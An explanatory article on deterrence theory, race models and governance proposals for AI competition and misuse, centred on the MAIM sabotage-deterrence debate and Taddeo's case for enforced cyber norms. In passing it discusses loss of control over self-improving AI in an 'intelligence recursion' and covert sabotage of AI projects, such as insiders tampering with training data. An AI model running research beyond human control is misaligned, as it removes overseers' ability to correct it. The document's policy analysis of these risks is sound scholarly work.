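# Norms, enforcement and deterrence in AI competition and misuse

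## What deterrence, norms and regimes are

Deterrence discourages an act by making actors expect that it will fail or be punished. A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, whether or not it has the force of law. A regime is a set of norms, rules and procedures that states or other actors accept for one area of conduct, such as trade or the protection of diplomats. Writers on security and economics developed these ideas for nuclear weapons, tariffs and crime, and now apply them to two concerns about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is competition, because states and companies racing to build the most capable systems may neglect safety or alarm one another. The second is misuse, in which some users deliberately use finished systems to cause harm, such as by hacking or making weapons.

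Opinions differ on what could restrain AI competition or misuse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers hold back because rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo argued that deterrence in cyberspace needs agreed norms and an authority to enforce them. Others are more sceptical and expect only modest, non-binding agreements.

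### Deterrence

Thomas Schelling, whose writings shaped nuclear strategy, treated deterrence as a mixture of threats and assurances that keeps an adversary from doing something unwanted. The political scientist Erica Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), follows him and distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which tries to change behaviour already under way. By that definition, a government that demands a rival shut down an existing AI project is practising compellence, even if it calls the demand deterrence.

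Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make an actor suffer for an act, while deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a parked car. Cameras and anti-theft devices send thieves to easier targets, though nobody has threatened them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that in practice countries have leaned towards punishment.

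To deter an act by threatening punishment, a government must be able to establish who carried out or ordered the act, to a standard that justifies a response. This is called attribution. The adversary must also know which act will trigger the punishment, and the punishment must threaten something the adversary values. Lonergan doubts that governments can meet these requirements when the act is developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has reliable indicators of when a rival is close to superintelligence, so it would be hard to draw a red line (a stated limit whose crossing is meant to bring a response). She thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more feasible.

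The penalty must also be credible, which depends partly on its size. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a punishment must harm the violator at least as much as the violation would benefit them. It need not equal the damage to the victim. If the punishment is far above that minimum, the adversary may doubt that anyone would carry it out, since retaliation also harms the punisher and can set off further rounds.

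Schelling's last condition is that the adversary must believe it will not be punished if it complies. A state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Lonergan notes that automated weapons could weaken this assurance, because an adversary may fear that nobody can call them off in time.

### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker brought this kind of reasoning to the study of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a violation pays when

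gain > chance of identification × chance of punishment once identified × penalty.

To simplify, suppose that a violation brings a gain of 10, the penalty is 50, and punishment is certain once the violator is identified. With a 10% chance of identification, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 5, which is less than the gain and so does not deter the violation. The expected penalty equals the gain at a 20% chance and rises to 15 at a 30% chance. A government that cannot raise the chance above 10% would have to threaten a penalty of more than 100, over ten times the gain, and a threat that large may no longer be credible.

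Each of the remedies proposed for AI works on a different part of the sum.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Chance of tracing a known breach to its author | A rise in identification from 10% to 30% lifts the expected penalty from 5 to 15 |
| Verification | Chance that a hidden breach comes to light at all | Same term: nobody can identify the author of a breach that nobody has noticed |
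| Agreed sanctions | Chance of punishment, and size of the penalty | If only half of identified violators face punishment, the expected penalty at 30% drops from 15 to 7.5 |
| Reassurance | Chance of punishment despite compliance | If compliant actors run a 15% risk of the same penalty, violating adds only 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 to what they expect to suffer |
| Denial | Expected gain | If the act succeeds only 40% of the time, the gain falls to 4, and even a 10% chance of identification deters |

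Verification means checking whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Usually the party is known and the act is hidden, as with a secret AI project. Attribution more often starts with a visible act by an unknown party, such as the hacking of a hospital. The reassurance row also shows how a threat can fail even when the penalty is large enough. At 30% identification, the violator still faces the full penalty, but everyone else faces so much of it too that complying no longer makes a party safe enough.

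This arithmetic is simplified, because it treats gains and penalties as known and assumes that the actor weighs a small chance of disaster in proportion to its probability. Deterrence also depends on the would-be violator's own estimate of the chance of being caught. A government that wrongly thinks its secrets are safe will act on the 10% figure, whatever its rivals can detect.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of race

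Rivalry can arise even between states that want only to be safe. Jervis (1978) gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When a rival arms in response, both states end up worse off. Because no international authority can make and enforce law, neither can safely rely on the other's good intentions, which may change with the next leader.

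*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. According to the paper, only the United States has so far promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence, and doing so could provoke China into racing.

Whether two such states can stop depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a small model of the choice. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people in most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking. Each state picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One state gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only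 one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

The tables below use the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. "Hold back" means continuing at the baseline pace, so even cautious states in this model are still building AGI. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first.

**Prisoner's dilemma (shared cost of racing, c = 1)**

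| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A lone racer has a 75% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 2, which averages 8, or 7 after subtracting the cost of 1. Racing is better than holding back whether the rival holds back (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both held back. A mutual promise to hold back does not solve it, since each state gains by breaking the promise even when it is sure the other will keep it.

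**Assurance game (shared cost of racing, c = 3)**

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **State 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

With a higher shared cost, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (6 against 5). If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing (3 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. This situation is also called the stag hunt, the trust dilemma or the coordination game. Mutual restraint can require considerable trust. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above two thirds.

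In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the expected advantage of sprinting ahead of a cautious rival is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which equals 2 in both tables. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this advantage is greater than c and an assurance game when it is less than c.

Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If racing in the first table carried an expected penalty of 1.5, a lone racer would get 5.5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the game would become an assurance game. With an expected penalty of 2.5, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Enforcement therefore matters more in a prisoner's dilemma, where it must remove the temptation to race, than in an assurance game, where reliable information about the rival may be enough.

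Researchers disagree about which of the two describes the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma. They reason that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a technology that powerful would also bring the greatest danger of war, of losing control of the system, and of a small group seizing power at home. States that understood this would prefer not to race, provided others did not. But an example in the paper shows that such restraint could be fragile. A government sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system, and a 20% risk that a rival will build one if it abstains. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

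*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between racing and pausing as depending on how heavily governments weigh a loss of control. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that a state would match a rival's pause once it rated catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio reached about 8.9. Between those ratios, the states face an assurance game, in which each would join a pause but not start one. The exact figures depend on assumptions that nobody can measure, but the gap between them is wide enough that this would hold across a broad range of beliefs.

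### Norms, regimes and enforcing authorities

In an assurance game, a norm by itself can produce much of the restraint needed, because each state prefers to hold back once it expects the others to do so. This is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, where the norm has to turn states away from the choice they would otherwise prefer.

Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) makes a similar distinction in the standard definition of a regime, which is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge. Krasner uses "norm" for a standard of behaviour stated as rights and obligations, and "rule" for a specific instruction to do or not do something. Regular behaviour alone does not make a regime. Armies showed restraint in the Korean War, such as not bombing certain sanctuaries, but Jervis declined to call this a regime because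 it followed from short-term calculation. A regime requires states to forgo some immediate advantage in the expectation that others will do the same later.

Breaking a norm does not necessarily destroy it. Krasner observed that spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects envoys, but their secrecy is a sign that the norm still holds. Iran's approval of the seizure of American diplomats challenged the norm itself. Krasner also discusses sceptics such as Susan Strange, who think the concept of a regime hides the real causes of behaviour, power and interest, and expect any regime to give way when those shift.

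High compliance is poor evidence against the sceptics, because states tend to sign agreements that require little of them. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The better measure is what they call depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs for cheating is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

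They were criticizing scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and who blamed breaches on vague wording or a lack of means more often than on defiance. For such breaches, help and consultation make more sense than punishment. The orchestra argument shows that a good record on undemanding agreements is not enough to infer that a demanding one would succeed without enforcement, though it does not prove that such an agreement must fail.

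An enforcing authority is a body with the power to investigate suspected breaches of a regime, name the violator and impose penalties. A regime can exist without one, as in the tariff model, where the parties punish each other by suspending the deal. An authority could raise two terms in the earlier sum, the chance of identification and the chance of punishment, if states gave it access and carried out its decisions.

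### Whom a threat could reach

Competition and misuse call for threats against different people. In a contest between states the target is a rival government, and Lonergan suggests threatening its data centres, their energy supply and its access to advanced chips. She adds that the target may instead be the private firms that build the technology, whose interests can differ from those of their governments. A government can threaten firms under its own jurisdiction, but not a foreign power, with fines or restrictions.

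Companies may also restrain one another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can race or show restraint. In the model, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low. Both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and at high risk restraint remains stable but unrestrained racing does not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

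Misuse involves far more potential culprits, and most of them own no data centre. The user may be a lone criminal, an organised group or a state's own hackers, and punishing them requires identifying and reaching them. If a government shelters the user, the threat may have to be directed at that government. Authorities can also press the company that made the model to make it refuse dangerous requests or to close accounts. The pressure deters the company by punishment, and the safeguards it adopts deter users by denial. This approach works poorly for open-weight models, because their trained parameters are public and anyone can run a copy outside the maker's control.

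A policy that helps with one problem can worsen the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates several possible futures on each danger separately. It gives a world of mutual sabotage threats a low risk of misuse and a high risk of war, and a world of light regulation a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of war. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour an international halt to frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. The low misuse rating also depends on security at the leading projects being strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere.

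## The case that threats of sabotage can restrain AI rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for restraining AI rivals by threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting ruin in return. MAIM replaces the threat of retaliation with a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

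The authors say they are describing incentives that states already have and suggesting how to keep those incentives from leading to war, not advocating attacks. They are less consistent about whether the balance exists yet. The paper presents MAIM as the default situation between AI powers, whereas in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* Hendrycks and Schmidt expected it to become the default as nations became aware of the possibility.

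### Why a rival's bid would threaten other states

The argument starts from what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

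A state that starts a recursion and keeps control of the result might be able to locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that works, and so escape nuclear retaliation. If it loses control, the system endangers every country. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control, given the safeguards available. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully therefore does little to reassure a rival, because it covers only the first danger and nobody can enforce it.

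Proponents cite the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as a precedent for preventive action. The United States never did so, which makes the case equally an example of restraint.

Some critics doubt that one state could gain so much. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney argues that an attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Yet he sees about a 70% chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence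 to disempower it. Because governments act on what they fear, that expectation matters more for MAIM than how many warheads would actually survive.

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. The first step is espionage against AI developers' messages, devices and premises. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers make chips fail more often. The third is overt cyberattacks, for instance against a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. The fourth is a physical strike on a data centre, which they think is probably unnecessary. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

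They think the attacker has a large advantage. A single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs have unpredictable results even when nobody interferes, so engineers may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. No existing defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could interfere throughout construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

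### Keeping the balance stable

Mutual vulnerability could lead to war as easily as to restraint, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways of managing it. Governments should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They should develop better cyberweapons to avoid resorting to missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. They should also agree not to fortify those data centres, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

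The stand-off is meant to be temporary, delaying superintelligence until relations between the great powers improve. Several countries could then supervise a slow recursion together, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

Terrorists have no large AI project to sabotage, so the strategy adds nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of their hands. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Licences would record every resale, and the chips would report their own location. Companies would protect their models' trained parameters from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Nonproliferation also supports deterrence by limiting the means of starting a dangerous project to states that have something to lose. The strategy's third element, competitiveness, includes making chips at home so that a war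 over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want AI companies to aim for security that would keep out the best foreign intelligence services. Achieving it could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. It would also alarm rivals, who could no longer see what the companies were doing.

### Instability and the nuclear analogy

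Within the month, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They questioned both the threat and the balance it was supposed to create, fearing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Their case, which Mazarr later restated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, was that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither country would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and that there was no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. A state that expected an attack might also speed up its AI development, because superintelligence could give it the means to prevent one.

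They also think the nuclear analogy counts against MAIM. As Mazarr explains, peace under MAD depended on secure second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead relies on striking first to keep order.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but reject the conclusion. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which rely on pre-emption. They argue that a state threatening sabotage does not need weapons that survive a first strike. Nor does it matter whether the saboteur can be identified, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back either way. They attribute instability to the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards conflict even without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder would at least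 give them steps short of war.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But part of the objection is that the doctrine would add a standing readiness to attack and a deliberate lack of protection. The comparison with Iran is also weak in the most important respect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. And the claim about attribution is hard to reconcile with the ladder, since Hendrycks and Khoja want each step to show the rival that concern is growing. Engineers who mistake an attack for a software fault won't see it as a warning, even if it delays their project.

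Their reply, from September 2025, appears to be the latest full statement of MAIM by its supporters. Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify a preventive attack. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest in intelligence, keep up in AI development, and disperse and harden its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise seek to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

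These proposals conflict with MAIM. Its supporters would see fortified data centres as a sign that a state was preparing to seek dominance, while Mazarr regards fortification as a way to remove the temptation to attack. A government could hardly follow both approaches. If one state fortified its data centres to reassure a rival that followed MAIM, the rival would see this as a provocation.

### Red lines and penalties

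*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests Hendrycks and colleagues' theory against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Abecassis does not oppose threats as such, and his institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI development, backed by a willingness to bomb a rogue data centre. Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not remain passive, but thinks their theory fails several of the conditions.

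| Condition | Doubt raised by Abecassis | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | Automated AI research comes so late that rivals may have no time to respond | A recursion would probably take months or years |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do | Security at most AI companies is lax, so rivals can spy on them |
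| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | Ordinary progress in programming also brings automated research closer | Some ambiguity can help to deter, and regular talks can reduce it |
| The threatened sabotage is feasible | It would probably delay a project without stopping it | Projects depend on large, exposed data centres and fragile supply chains |
| The will to carry it out is credible | Open attacks risk escalation, though a ladder may help to show resolve | States will see a threat to their survival, and norms will adapt |
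| The cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for possible world dominance | Protecting a project is costly, and defiance invites stronger measures |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Deep uncertainty could make leaders cautious or reckless | MAD worked even though its assumptions, including rationality, came under strain |

The dispute over red lines is partly about speed. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival might notice it too late. To gain time, Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could see these more easily, but a line there would hold back most advanced AI, including its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to start with a line at the recursion and add earlier ones if better transparency allows it.

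They also deny that a red line must be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. But a government that disables a power grid knows it has attacked someone, whereas AI companies automate their research gradually, in steps that look much alike. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify a response.

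Another problem, according to Rehman and colleagues, is that a state that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 5. If the only penalty is losing the project, sabotage must succeed more than 95% of the time to make the project not worth starting. If successful sabotage also causes wider damage worth 50, the required rate falls to about 63%. The risk of losing control of the superintelligence would lower both figures by making success less valuable, but only for a government that takes the risk seriously.

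In deterrence theory, sabotaging the project is denial, while causing wider damage is punishment. Abecassis argues that denial alone is probably too weak, and that adding punishment makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In strategy exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game may take risks that governments would not.

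Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could steer a rival towards safer ones, and the cost of protecting a project would leave less money for research. If the rival continued anyway, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger action. This is a good argument that threats could slow a determined state, but that is a more modest claim than the 2025 paper's claim that no power would dare to make the attempt.

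### What intelligence services can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries about two kinds of detection error. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, leading to an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model design that lets China pull ahead. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, also published the reply.

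Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but watching them does not show improvements in algorithms. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than its American competitors. The model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Spies would also have to follow a dozen or more American laboratories, several in Europe and others in China, some with many sites. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because Western companies are poorly protected while Chinese ones have close ties to a state with few limits on its counterintelligence.

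A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the victim cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. States also have a reason to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. Arnold worries most about a spiral of suspicion. If each side believes the other will attack once superintelligence is near, each may want to attack earlier, even on thin evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also expect governments to put great effort into watching for a recursion, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology. The escalation ladder offers some protection against false alarms, because wrongly hacking a laboratory does less harm than wrongly bombing it, but it doesn't help if nobody notices a project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet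 of AI researchers working for months would be hard to hide, which is plausible if their estimate of the time is right.

### Does the threat depend on a norm?

A government that sabotaged a foreign AI company for building a better model would look like the aggressor to most of the world. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival's bid for dominance is the act of aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. They admit that few people see it this way yet, but argue that "norms will adapt to strategic realities". They say most people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. States will probably find it easier to justify disrupting a rival's project as security officials come to understand superintelligence.

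So they agree that attitudes must change, but don't think states must negotiate the change first. They argue that the norm follows an understanding of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues had already written that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only a collective recognition of the strategic situation.

For threats of sabotage to deter reliably, each government must know that starting a recursion will bring an attack. It must also see a limited attack as a response to the recursion, not as the opening of a war that calls for full retaliation. Together these expectations amount to a norm, even if nobody writes it down. Sabotage itself can work without the norm, but deterrence is unreliable without it because a government that sees nothing unusual in its own AI programme has no reason to expect punishment for it.

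The paper relies on agreed norms more openly elsewhere, where it calls for formal understandings against fortifying data centres and an international ban on publishing the parameters of models with expert-level knowledge of virology.

The norm against a recursion may not form in time, and the history of MAD is not very encouraging. When the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they had lived with nuclear weapons for 27 years and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. A norm against building superintelligence would have to take hold before anyone had seen a superintelligence. If governments recognise the danger only when a recursion is visibly under way, they may have only a few months to agree on what it means.

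There is little sign of the norm so far. Mazarr reports that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It doubts that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", though it says an evident intelligence explosion could change this. It also quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which treats AI dominance as a policy goal rather than a grave escalation.

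Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM can begin with espionage and sabotage alone, while more stable forms also include verification and enforcement. They expect states to accept inspections only under pressure from the threat of sabotage. They therefore see deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, and doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt that nobody could police.

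Abecassis finds this circular. A government needs to know whether its rival has crossed a red line before it can credibly threaten to respond, but it may need inspections to find out. It could demand inspections by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI projects, but such blackmail seems to have no precedent, and states would have reason to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with rough red lines and refine them through continuing talks. That could resolve the circularity if spies can learn enough at the start to make the first threats credible.

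## The case for norms backed by an enforcing authority

Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to come first and norms and inspections to follow. But Taddeo, of the Oxford Internet Institute, had earlier concluded that although retaliation could discourage some cyberattacks, conflicts in cyberspace would keep escalating without binding norms and an authority to enforce them.

Taddeo treats AI as a weapon and a means of defence in her two main articles on this, from 2017 and 2018. She does not discuss restrictions on building the most capable models, so her argument needs some adapting to apply to an AI race.

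### Why ordinary deterrence fails in cyberspace

Taddeo (2018), in *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace*, argues that the usual conditions for deterrence are hard to meet in cyberspace. Attackers can hide their identities. A response should be proportionate to the expected damage, which is hard to measure because most attacks destroy nothing physical. Networks also cross borders, so it is unclear where each state's authority ends.

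Attackers also have a lasting advantage. Taddeo explained in *Deterrence by Norms to Stop Interstate Cyber Attacks* (2017) that every computer system contains flaws, and that an attacker with enough time, means and determination will find one. Blocking an attack does little to weaken the attacker, who can easily try again.

Stevens (2012), in *A Cyberwar of Ideas?*, similarly found that cyber deterrence satisfied none of six elements of classical nuclear deterrence listed by the political scientist Patrick Morgan. For example, a nuclear power can threaten the same cities for decades, but a defender who cannot locate an attacker's computers has nothing to threaten. Stevens still thought weak deterrence might be worth having, because a single failure in cyberspace would not destroy a society.

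Governments have added to the difficulty by refusing to say which attacks would make them respond. An American intelligence official gave two reasons for this "strategic ambiguity": a clear red line invites rivals to do anything short of it, and it forces the government to respond or lose credibility when somebody crosses it. Taddeo objects that ambiguity leaves governments free to carry out their own attacks, and that the absence of limits encourages an arms race.

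Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think some ambiguity can help deter a bid for superintelligence. Both views could be right. A state is unlikely to test a vague threat when a mistake might bring a missile strike, but it can test one at little risk through hundreds of small hacking operations.

### Retaliation before threats

Taddeo nevertheless thinks that states can deter cyberattacks if they stop copying the methods of nuclear deterrence. Her replacement has three elements, which she calls target identification, retaliation and demonstration. The defender identifies the attacking computer system, without needing to know who controls it, and strikes back at that system. This demonstrates that the defender can and will retaliate, which should discourage the same opponent from attacking again.

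The first attack may well succeed. Under nuclear deterrence, a government that has to carry out its threat has already failed, but Taddeo expects a reputation for retaliating to come only from actually retaliating. She writes that deterrence must shift "from threatening to prevailing". In 2018 she thought AI could already find an attacking system and strike back. In a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems had repaired their own flaws while attacking those of their opponents.

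The weak point is that the attacker may lose little. Hackers often work through computers they have rented or hijacked, so a counter-attack might disable a hospital's server in a third country. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an attack brings a gain of 10. If retaliation is certain but destroys only a rented server worth 1 to the attacker, the attacker still comes out ahead. To threaten something more valuable, the defender usually has to know who the attacker is. Taddeo's method avoids the delay of attribution, but the penalty is probably smaller.

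Even where retaliation works, she does not expect it to bring stability. Automated attacks and responses are fast and involve many systems at once, so people have less control over them. A response may spread further than intended or do more damage than the original attack. An automated defence could also misclassify a rival's retaliation as a new attack, and two such systems could escalate before any official understood what had started it.

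In 2018, Taddeo and her colleague Luciano Floridi raised this concern in the *Nature* article *Regulate artificial intelligence to avert cyber arms race*, pointing to the damage that attacks were already doing. The WannaCry program had crippled computers across Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, leading hospitals to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. Taddeo and Floridi called for red lines between legal and illegal attacks, criteria for proportionate responses, and sanctions. They argued that no state could settle these matters alone, so NATO and the European Union should prepare the ground for an initiative led by the United Nations.

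### From voluntary norms to an authority

The G7 governments had already declared some norms in April 2017, including that states should not attack critical infrastructure and should encourage the reporting of software flaws. Taddeo valued these norms because they set the red lines that governments had avoided drawing. But she thought the declaration was a formality because the norms were voluntary.

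Her example is WannaCry, which exploited a flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret. The United States had signed the declaration, but nobody penalised it for this. The timing weakens the example, since Microsoft had released a patch a month before the declaration. But a UN expert group with an American member had already drafted the same principle in 2015.

Taddeo concludes that states should make the norms binding and create an independent authority to enforce them. In the 2018 article, she gives the authority four functions:

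1. ensuring that states comply with the norms;
2. investigating attacks that a state may have run or sponsored, in order to attribute them;
3. exposing breaches;
4. imposing adequate sanctions and punishments.

In the 2017 version, the authority would also convene states to agree on the norms. Taddeo ruled out letting governments verify their own compliance, which she regarded as equivalent to voluntary norms.

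She also rejects an authority led by private companies or shared among governments, companies and other groups. Microsoft proposed something like this in February 2017 as part of a "Digital Geneva Convention". Governments would promise not to attack civilians' technology, and an independent organisation with private-sector experts would investigate attacks and publish its findings. Taddeo thinks this would give the private sector too much responsibility. She also expects a private-led body to be too weak to withstand the heavy political pressure that comes with accusing governments.

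She chooses the UN Security Council, which already has resources, political standing and coercive power. She cites Article 26 of the UN Charter, which makes the Council responsible for formulating plans to regulate armaments. This is a thin legal basis for an enforcing authority, because the Council only submits these plans to the UN's members, and it has never produced such a plan. Its power to impose sanctions or authorise force comes from Chapter VII of the Charter and applies only when the Council finds a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

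### Rival norms

An authority can enforce binding norms only if states first agree what the norms should be. Stevens describes how far apart states were in 2011. The United States wanted voluntary cooperation and a free flow of information across borders. Russia wanted a binding treaty that would also protect governments from foreign information they considered harmful. Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct that covered threats to a country's "spiritual and cultural environment". Many critics saw this as a defence of censorship.

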